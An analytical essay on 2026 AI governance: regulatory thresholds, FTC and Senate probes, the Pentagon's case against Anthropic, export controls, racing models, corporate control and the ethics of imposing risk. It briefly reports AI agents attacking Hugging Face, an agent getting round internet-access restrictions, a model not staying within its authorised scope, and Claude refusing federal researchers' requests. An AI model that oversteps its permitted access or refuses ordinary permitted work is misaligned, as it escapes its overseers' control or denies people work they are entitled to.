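Other tests would cover this company. Its model used more than ten times the EU's compute threshold, and the EU has no revenue test. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Few companies can afford such a training run without large sales, so the gap is probably small now. But AI start-ups can raise billions before they sell anything, and a spending test would close most of the gap without burdening small firms that train small models.

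### Investigations and voluntary promises

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an industry-wide investigation that includes Anthropic and OpenAI. An FTC official confirmed it on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. Because the investigation covers the whole industry, it isn't evidence that one company is worse than another.

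To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. This test fits a chatbot that harms its users better than it fits a small chance of extinction. A deception case could be easier to bring against a company that had told customers about a safeguard it wasn't using.

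Members of Congress can question a company without proving anything first. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such inquiries can bring out documents and testimony that a company would not have published, but they cannot end in a fine, and politicians may choose their targets for publicity.

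Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers. In principle, these powers would let the Commission check many of the claims that scorecard compilers have to take on trust.

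The White House relies on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Signing it is also weak evidence of safety, because the signatories include both the company the Future of Life Institute ranked highest and xAI, which the institute gave a failing grade. The auditors' findings, and whether the companies publish them, will be more informative.

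### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The US military had used Claude since 2024 and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for AI's surveillance capabilities.

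Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. When it refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

The government's best argument is that an army can't rely on a supplier that may object halfway through an operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon also pointed out that Claude had refused requests from researchers at one federal agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms.

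Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety. On 27 August the district court in California agreed, finding unlawful retaliation. The government had conceded that Anthropic could not access its models once the military had deployed them, and that they were no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security. The refusals at the agency came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

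The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The two courts applied different laws to the same events. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the second law doesn't require hostile intent. It also found that Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice.

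On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but the California ruling blocks the wider ban.

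The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, and the district court accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic endangers the public. The Pentagon's concern was that the company might refuse to help, whereas most critics of AI companies fear that their models will do too much.

### The export controls of June 2026

The export controls came closer to what safety campaigners worry about. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring permission before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company switched off both models for all customers that day.

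Mythos was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and Fable was a version with extra safeguards for public use. The government said that a trusted partner, which turned out to be Amazon, had found a way round those safeguards (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern (Anthropic, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*).

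Anthropic's reply about marginal risk is only partly convincing, because the harm a broken safeguard allows depends on what the model can do. If Fable without its safeguards was as capable as Mythos, similar weaknesses in less capable models would be less serious. But the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how well the method worked.

The Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos to some American organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with officials on standards for future models. They add that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can govern access to AI models. The episode also affected OpenAI, which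 limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government picking the customers.

### How much proof is enough

The processes differ widely in what officials must show before they can act:

| Process | What officials must show | What can follow |
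|---|---|---|
| Size thresholds | That the developer is over the line | Duties to test, publish or report |
| Fine under SB 53 | In court, that the company probably broke the law or its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| FTC unfairness case | Substantial injury, actual or likely, that benefits don't outweigh | Orders to change the practice |
| Congressional inquiry | Nothing | Testimony and publicity |
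| Supply-chain designation, as upheld in Washington | That the judgement of risk was reasonable | Exclusion from military contracts |
| Export controls of June 2026 | Nothing in public | Two models withdrawn from all customers for at least two weeks |

Many critics want to reverse the burden of proof so that companies must show their systems are safe before continuing, as in Stuart Russell's one-in-a-hundred-million standard. No American law in the table requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. SB 53 does reverse the burden in one situation. If an employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to a punishment, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

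There is a good argument for acting on less proof when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster 100 times as harmful as delaying its release. The expected harm from releasing it is ten times the harm from the delay (0.10 × 100 = 10). But a regulator who had to prove that disaster was more likely than not could not justify the delay.

A low standard of proof is dangerous because officials can use it against a company they dislike. The two most drastic actions of 2026 relied on a four-page memorandum and an unpublished security concern, and a court found that one of them was partly retaliation for criticism. Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to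 Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in such limits, but so do its critics, who may one day want a court to uphold an order against it. A workable compromise would let officials pause a release on fairly modest evidence, but require them to show that evidence to an independent reviewer within days and to provide stronger proof to extend the pause.

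## Whether commercial success raises or lowers the risk

Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each in its record-breaking listing, raising $79.4 billion before fees (CIOL, *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut*, 2026). It raised another $26 billion in a private sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

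The company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up 1,300 per cent on a year earlier, with an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, according to WGCU. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.96 billion, and by the end of October sales were running at $81 billion a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

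Money on this scale could make Anthropic safer or more dangerous. People who disagree about which is more likely are often thinking of different effects of success.

### Five effects of success

Success exposes more people to a company's products. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year, growing from 20 million users to 200 million raises the number harmed from 20 to 200. But total harm falls if the new users would otherwise have chosen a more harmful chatbot. Catastrophic risk depends much less on sales. One user who gets help making a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe, and so could a model that only the developer's own staff use.

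Success also pays for safety research, monitoring and better security, but the same money pays for stronger models. In the formula for residual risk, if C (the chance that a company's system can cause serious harm) doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, F (the chance that its safeguards fail) has to halve to keep the risk the same.

Growth can also leave a company with spending commitments that it can meet only by growing further. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly ten times its annual revenue at October's rate. He reports that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. The money it raised in November brings the total to about $236 billion, less than a third of those commitments. The payments presumably fall due over many years, but most of the money still has to come from future sales, loans or new shares, which gives the company a strong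 reason not to fall behind its competitors.

Rich companies also have political influence. Anthropic's founders held a combined stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price and have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Some of that roughly $120 billion could pay for safety research or campaigns for regulation. But one analytics firm expects index-tracking funds to buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Millions of savers would then own a little of Anthropic, and politicians may hesitate to pass a law that lowers its share price.

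Fifth, customers who pay for reliability give Anthropic a commercial reason to provide it. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants an agent that follows instructions and doesn't leak data. Anthropic had 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year by the end of September, up from about 1,500 nine months earlier. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing".

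Commercial success and safety reinforce each other only for faults that customers notice and care about. A bank has little reason to ask how well Anthropic protects its model weights, or what its agents do during internal tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By October, the company was telling investors that its growth had accelerated since it launched its GPT-6 Astra model, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Customers didn't desert OpenAI after the attack, though sales might have grown faster without it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a weaker third quarter partly because people disliked several of its models and found Astra impressive.

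### How a smaller lead reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition affects AI safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

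In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety below *s* minus the leader's lead, so overtaking is worth at most (*s* − lead) to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − enmity). The rival has no reason to overtake as long as the second figure is at least as large as the first, which gives the highest safety the leader can afford:

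**Leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity**

If this comes to more than 1, the leader can be completely safe.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

Halving the lead triples the chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.2, a leader that kept its safety at 0.8 would lose, because the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.6. The rival would prefer a nearly 60 per cent chance of its own success to an 80 per cent chance of the leader's, which it values half as much. Once the leader has cut its safety to 0.4, the rival would have to go below 0.2 to win and would gain nothing by doing so. The last row shows that halving the enmity makes up for halving the lead.

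In this model, commercial success lowers the risk if it widens the leader's lead, and raises the risk if it helps the second company catch up. Anthropic's listing could do both. It gave Anthropic $105 billion, but investors think a strong debut will encourage other companies to list, and OpenAI may do so as early as 2027.

Adding competitors usually raises the chance of disaster. Suppose enmity is at its maximum and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If no team knows how capable any team is, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If every team knows every team's capability, the figures are 67 and 83 per cent. Openness about capabilities can therefore be harmful in a race, which counts against asking companies to disclose as much as possible. The model doesn't include openness about safeguards, which could reduce enmity or show rivals that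 they needn't skimp on safety.

The model covers a single race and treats each team's capability as a matter of luck. Real companies buy capability with money from customers and investors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a commercial prize to a model in which three developers choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. When they race, they get from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months. A shared rule, set to maximise the developers' joint payoff, would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent.

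Gan traces the gap in catastrophe risk to two causes: each developer wants to win the prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Removing the prize first closes over 90 per cent of the gap. The prize accounts for less of the gap if the other cause is removed first, and its average share over both orders is 65 per cent. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, that average falls to 44 per cent.

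Gan's model is also a reason to doubt that more safety research is enough. In the model, if every developer raised safety research from 5 per cent of its computing power to 25 per cent and kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 per cent.

These numbers are illustrative. The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the prize to make the developers race as fast as the scenario assumes, so the prize's importance is partly built in. If the takeoff took less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 per cent, no prize strength would produce the assumed speed.

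*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that fear of coming second makes players race however large the catastrophe is. Everyone suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so it doesn't affect each player's choice between moving now and waiting. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, fear of disaster stops the rival from abandoning safety entirely. Which model is more realistic depends on whether executives believe their own caution changes the odds of disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that they should believe this, because racing makes opponents more likely to race and the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem.

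There is a little evidence about how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. The experiment is far removed from decisions at a company with billions of dollars at stake, but it suggests that success reduces the pressure on the leader to develop unsafely and increases that pressure on its competitors.

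### What airlines and factories show

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller airlines. This is the most direct evidence that financial health makes companies safer, though bad management might cause both the losses and the accidents.

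*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) has better evidence about cause. It uses several methods to isolate the effect of a company's finances on workplace injuries. The data came from a yearly survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, according to Carrier Management (2016). Injury rates rose with a company's debt and after unexpected losses of cash, and fell after unexpected gains. Companies were also worth substantially less when their injury rates were higher. Cutting back on safety therefore doesn't seem to have benefited companies financially, so those that did it were probably short of money at the time.

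Profit targets affect safety differently from profits. Caskey and Ozel (2017) used Occupational Safety and Health Administration records to compare injury rates at companies that had just met or slightly beaten financial analysts' forecasts with those at companies that had missed them or beaten them comfortably. The Pump Handle reports that the companies close to the forecast had more injuries. Managers who are about to miss a target can hurry workers or put off maintenance, and nobody outside the company will notice for some time. They have less to gain from doing so if they are certain to miss the target anyway.

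Airlines show the same pattern. Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, as summarised by BYU, found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. They became 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent that its results were above or below the target. This complicates Rose's result, because airlines far below their targets were also safer than those close to target.

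These studies have conflicting implications for Anthropic. Its plentiful cash should lower the risk. But its commitments to buy computing power are somewhat like debt, and as a listed company it now has analysts' forecasts to meet. If Caskey and Ozel's result applies to Anthropic, its most dangerous quarters will be those in which it only just meets those forecasts. Safety testing, like maintenance, is also easy to cut quietly.

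The largest difference is that an AI company spends much of its money on more capable models, so the hazard grows along with the budget for controlling it, while airlines don't become more dangerous by investing their profits. Accidents and injuries are also common enough to count, and researchers could get the figures from government records. Nobody can count AI catastrophes, and outsiders learn about most lesser incidents from the companies themselves. A plane crash also kills an airline's own customers and frightens off others, whereas an AI disaster could mainly harm people who never bought anything from the company.

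### Promises to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each promised to stop developing or releasing a model if its safeguards were inadequate. Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found all four have since weakened or dropped that promise. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

These four companies are also the institute's top four, and they include the two developers whose sales have grown most visibly. But only companies that made pledges could break them, so the list is weak evidence on whether success is to blame. Over the same period, models improved, rivals got closer, and governments mostly failed to pass the rules that companies had anticipated in their pledges.

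Anthropic's case has the clearest link to competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's safety depends on its lead. More commercial success would then make a pause more likely if it widened Anthropic's lead. But that lead shrinks under the conditions where the model predicts the most danger, and Anthropic itself judges how large it is. After a quarter in which OpenAI gained ground, Anthropic could hardly have claimed a significant lead.

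The prospectus makes it even less likely that the company will pause on its own. Mowshowitz reads it as ruling out slower progress unless the whole industry slows. Shareholders will also expect the company to carry out its plan to have AI drive its research. Amodei has asked for laws to limit the speed of that process, and such laws could now reduce the value of his employees' shares.

### Pauses that happened

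Companies did stop some work in 2026, at some commercial cost. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped more training after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Meta said it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, and Anthropic gave up military business rather than accept the Pentagon's terms.

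The shelved release is the best evidence that a commercial company will hold back a model. OpenAI was trying to raise money before Anthropic's listing, and a new flagship model would have helped. A company close to running out of cash might have released the model anyway, so commercial success may have made the decision easier.

But OpenAI already had Astra on sale, and most of the pauses lasted only weeks. Several followed failures that had become public or were likely to. These pauses show that the companies will accept delay after something has gone wrong. It is harder to know whether a company would give up its lead because of a danger that only its own staff could see, since no pause in 2026 clearly caused a company to lose its lead.

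People who argue that commercial success lowers risk can also point out that the best-selling specialist developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have the highest grades in the institute's index. A random ranking of the nine companies would put those two on top one time in 36, so luck is a possible but not very good explanation. Disclosure is a better explanation, because a rich company can pay people to write policies, publish long reports and answer the institute's survey, all of which improve its grade. Anthropic's founders also all came from OpenAI, so the two companies may have had similar habits before they had sales.

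Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations statistically, but wealth alone isn't enough for a good grade. Meta received a D+, and in August it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over children's safety.

### Who could stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders expected commercial pressure and designed the company to resist it. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Directors of an ordinary company have less freedom to put the public first.

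Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that a special class of shares lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors. The trustees can now elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

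The seven founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of them can decide. The ordinary shareholders, including everyone who bought shares in November, have the remaining 49.9 per cent.

| Who | What they could do about a dangerous release | Main limit |
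|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | Stop it at once | They also have to pay the company's bills |
| The board | Overrule the managers or replace the chief executive | Depends on managers for much of its information |
| The Trust | Replace most of the directors | Cannot dismiss the chief executive itself |
| The founders' special share | Decide who fills the remaining board seats | Does not elect the Trust's directors |
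| Public shareholders | Complain, propose votes or sell | The founders can outvote them |

The Trust's power is slow to use. If managers decided to release a dangerous model, the trustees would have to find out and persuade or replace the directors, and the board would have to act before the release. The trustees can act faster only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument, because Anthropic's safety policy then requires their approval.

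The Trust can also be overruled or ended. In June, before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee fits that description. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They know about regulation and government, but neither is an AI researcher.

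A board's legal powers may matter less than what employees will tolerate. OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Within five days, Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable equity forced his return, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors at the time that this couldn't happen at Anthropic.

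The listing makes that assurance harder to rely on, because it has made thousands of current and former staff millionaires on paper. Directors who stopped an important model might face a revolt from the people they need to keep the company running. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than OpenAI's did, as Hubinger's and Marks's statements suggest, but no large fall in the share price has tested that commitment.

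The structure protects the founders equally well whether they want to be careful or reckless. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus warns investors that Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, and ordinary shareholders couldn't easily punish the founders for that. Meta's leaders, on the other hand, spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at annual meetings. Shareholders sometimes see a danger before managers do, if only because it would cost them money.

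Much therefore depends on the judgement of seven people. Once most of them have left, their special share will disappear and the Trust will have the most say over the board. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which will make a sudden takeover harder but also slow attempts to replace a careless board.

### Would others build it anyway?

Companies often answer criticism by saying that if they stopped, somebody else would build the same thing. As the first section's example showed, a company's marginal risk can then be small or even negative. It depends on how much of the company's work its rivals would take over, and how dangerous that work would be in their hands:

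**Marginal risk = R × (1 − a × d)**

R is the company's residual risk, *a* is the share of its work that rivals would take over if it stopped, and *d* is how dangerous that work would be at the rivals, as a multiple of how dangerous it is at the company. Suppose *a* is 70 per cent. The company then adds nothing to the total risk if *d* is about 1.43, meaning that the work would be 43 per cent more dangerous at its rivals, and it lowers the total risk if *d* is higher.

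That leaves out the company's effect on its rivals' own work. Suppose the rivals are 50 per cent more dangerous than the company, which gives a marginal risk of minus 0.001. If competition with the company also makes them hurry, raising their existing risk from 0.050 to 0.055, the total change in risk is plus 0.004, so the company adds to the danger even though it is safer than they are.

Nobody has good measurements of *a* or *d*, but the claim that rivals would take over everything is probably too strong. In Gan's model, when one developer slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others also slow, but by less. The industry gets some of the benefit, though much less than if the rule applied to everyone. Gan warns that rivals may respond differently if the prize is structured differently.

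The argument is also less convincing for a leader than for a follower. If a company several months behind the frontier closed, other developers would already have models as good as the ones it was building. A leader has something nobody else has yet, such as the advantage Anthropic described to investors of using each version of Claude to help build the next. If that advantage is hard to copy, other developers couldn't easily replace Anthropic.

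A pause may be worthwhile even if, as the company could answer, rivals would catch up within a few months. In Gan's baseline, delaying the whole industry by one month cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 73, because researchers use the time to learn how to make later models safer. The benefit would be smaller on less alarming assumptions, and a one-month pause by one company would not delay the whole industry by a month.

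Companies that act on this argument can also help make it true. If ten companies each keep going because the other nine will, each may be right about the others, and all ten go on creating a risk that none of them would choose. *Against racing to AGI* compares supporters' view of this situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper disputes that the real choice has this form, but even if it does, a binding agreement would leave everyone better off.

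So a company that believes the argument should want rules that bind its rivals as well as itself. Anthropic has asked for such rules, which counts in its favour. The White House accord it signed in September doesn't provide them, because it sets no limit on how fast companies develop their models, and Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. Anthropic could go further by publishing the terms on which it would slow down, including which rivals would have to join and how anyone would check that they had. Outsiders could then judge much more easily whether its rivals really are the reason it doesn't slow down.

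## When public opposition to a company is justified

If Anthropic is right that its rivals would carry on without it and be less careful, that would be a good answer to the charge that it makes the world more dangerous. But it would not fully answer people who complain that nobody asked them whether they were willing to bear the risk.

### Why imposing a risk can be wrong

If a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, he wrongs the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire, the stranger never finds out and no harm results.

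But drivers also impose risks on strangers, and nobody could live under a rule that forbade this. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tries to separate the two cases in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). He presumes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but he allows an exception when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and most of them impose similar risks when they drive, whereas the sleeping stranger gets nothing in return for the risk.

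Frontier AI is somewhere in between. Most people could gain from new medicines, but shareholders stand to gain far more, and an extinction would kill people who have never used a chatbot along with Anthropic's founders. On Hansson's view, a company would have to show that the people it exposes to risk share fairly in the benefits. Showing that the total benefits exceed the total risks would not be enough.

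The American legal philosopher John Oberdiek explains the wrong differently in *Imposing Risk* (2017). He thinks that imposing a risk reduces people's autonomy by taking away safe options. For example, someone who hides traps in a field leaves fewer safe ways across it, even for a walker who misses every trap. This account fits AI less neatly, because a small chance of catastrophe barely changes most people's daily choices. But nobody can move away from a risk of extinction, whereas people who dislike living near a chemical plant can sometimes move.

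A developer can't get consent from eight billion people, and requiring it would let any one person block any invention. Approval by an elected government is the usual substitute. If a legislature had examined the risk and set a limit, people would have a weaker complaint against a company that stayed within it. But the AI laws in Europe and the American states don't set a maximum level of catastrophic risk.

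The size of the risk matters too. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is about 1 per cent a year, roughly 100 times the British limit for a nuclear plant. If the estimate is ten times too high, the risk is still ten times that limit. But a sceptic who thinks it is a million times too high can accept everything Hansson says and still deny that the companies are wronging anyone in this way.

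### Breaking the law

Having a complaint does not by itself entitle people to break the law. Civil disobedience is open, non-violent and principled law-breaking meant to change a law, policy or practice. The best-known account of when it is justified comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*. He wrote about a nearly just democracy, and set three conditions:

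1. The wrong is substantial and clear, and preferably one that stands in the way of correcting other wrongs.
2. The protesters have made ordinary political appeals in good faith, and these have failed.
3. If many groups have an equally good case, they co-ordinate so that their combined law-breaking doesn't undermine a just constitution.

Rawls called these presumptions and allowed for exceptions. In his view, protesters may break a law they don't object to, such as trespass law. He required them to act openly and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they are sincere and respect the legal system as a whole. He also wanted them to consider whether the protest would injure innocent third parties or only provoke retaliation.

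Rawls's first condition is hard for people who fear superhuman AI to meet. He had in mind wrongs that anyone can see, such as denying a minority the vote. He thought ordinary politics should normally settle economic questions, because the answers depend on "theoretical and speculative beliefs" and a lot of statistics. Whether AI will escape human control is at least as speculative as the effects of a tax.

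Philosophers have had this argument before, about nuclear weapons. Ronald Dworkin thought civil disobedience against them was unjustifiable to the extent that it depended on judgements of policy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*. Robert Goodin replied that the line between policy and justice is arbitrary. Protesters can also answer that leaving speculative questions to ordinary politics is sensible partly because a country can undo mistakes such as a bad tax, but voters could not reverse an extinction. That is a good reason to relax Rawls's first condition for irreversible harms, but not to drop it, because the protesters still have to persuade people who don't share their assumptions.

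Rawls was also writing about citizens and their state. The protesters he describes appeal to the majority, which can change the law. Someone who sits in Anthropic's doorway to demand that Congress ban recursive self-improvement is still appealing to the majority, and the company's office is mainly a good place to do it. But a protester who means to stay there until the company gives in has stopped trying to persuade voters. Rawls gives that protester little support, since he held that civil disobedience may warn people but "is not itself a threat". Later writers have accepted civil disobedience against private targets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions banks, health insurers, laboratories and factory farms.

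Kimberley Brownlee, in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), defines civil disobedience more loosely. She thinks its essential feature is a sincere attempt to communicate, so it can involve some violence, and a protester may act secretly if she takes responsibility afterwards. Brownlee still excludes attempts to coerce. She also defends a moral right to civil disobedience that covers even unjustified acts. If she is right, a protester who turns out to be wrong about AI may still have a moral claim not to be punished.

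Candice Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). She argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in danger, can also require people to resist injustice. This may sometimes involve what she calls uncivil disobedience, which can be covert, evasive or offensive. Brownlee and Delmas both give protesters more freedom in how they act. But Delmas's duty arises only where there is injustice, so anyone who invokes it against an AI company first has to show that an injustice exists.

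### Pressure through the market

Most people who oppose a company will never break a law over it, but they may stop buying from it. The philosopher Waheed Hussain objected in 2012 that this can amount to private lawmaking. Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, set out his argument before criticising it. Hussain gives the example of a rich person who bribes officials to spend more on healthcare for the poor. The result is good, but the process is wrong. He thinks that shoppers who use their buying power to change how other people behave are also deciding public questions, so they should follow something like democratic rules:

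- They must not deprive anyone of basic liberties.
- They must pursue a reasonable idea of the common good.
- The democratic process must not have dealt with the issue already.
- The way they decide what to demand must be representative and open to debate.
- It must produce standards and arguments that could be a basis for legislation.
- They must aim to raise awareness and, if necessary, put the issue before lawmakers.

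One reason for these rules is that groups with very different aims can use the same methods. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* asks whether people who are entitled to pressure companies over carbon emissions are also entitled to pressure pharmacies not to stock the morning-after pill. Similarly, a group that wanted chatbots to stop answering questions about abortion could use all the same methods as a group that wanted to stop recursive self-improvement.

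A boycott against recursive self-improvement would satisfy most of Hussain's conditions. Lawmakers could turn its demand into legislation, which is what many of the people making the demand want. The condition that it be representative would be harder to meet, because nobody elects the organisers of a boycott.

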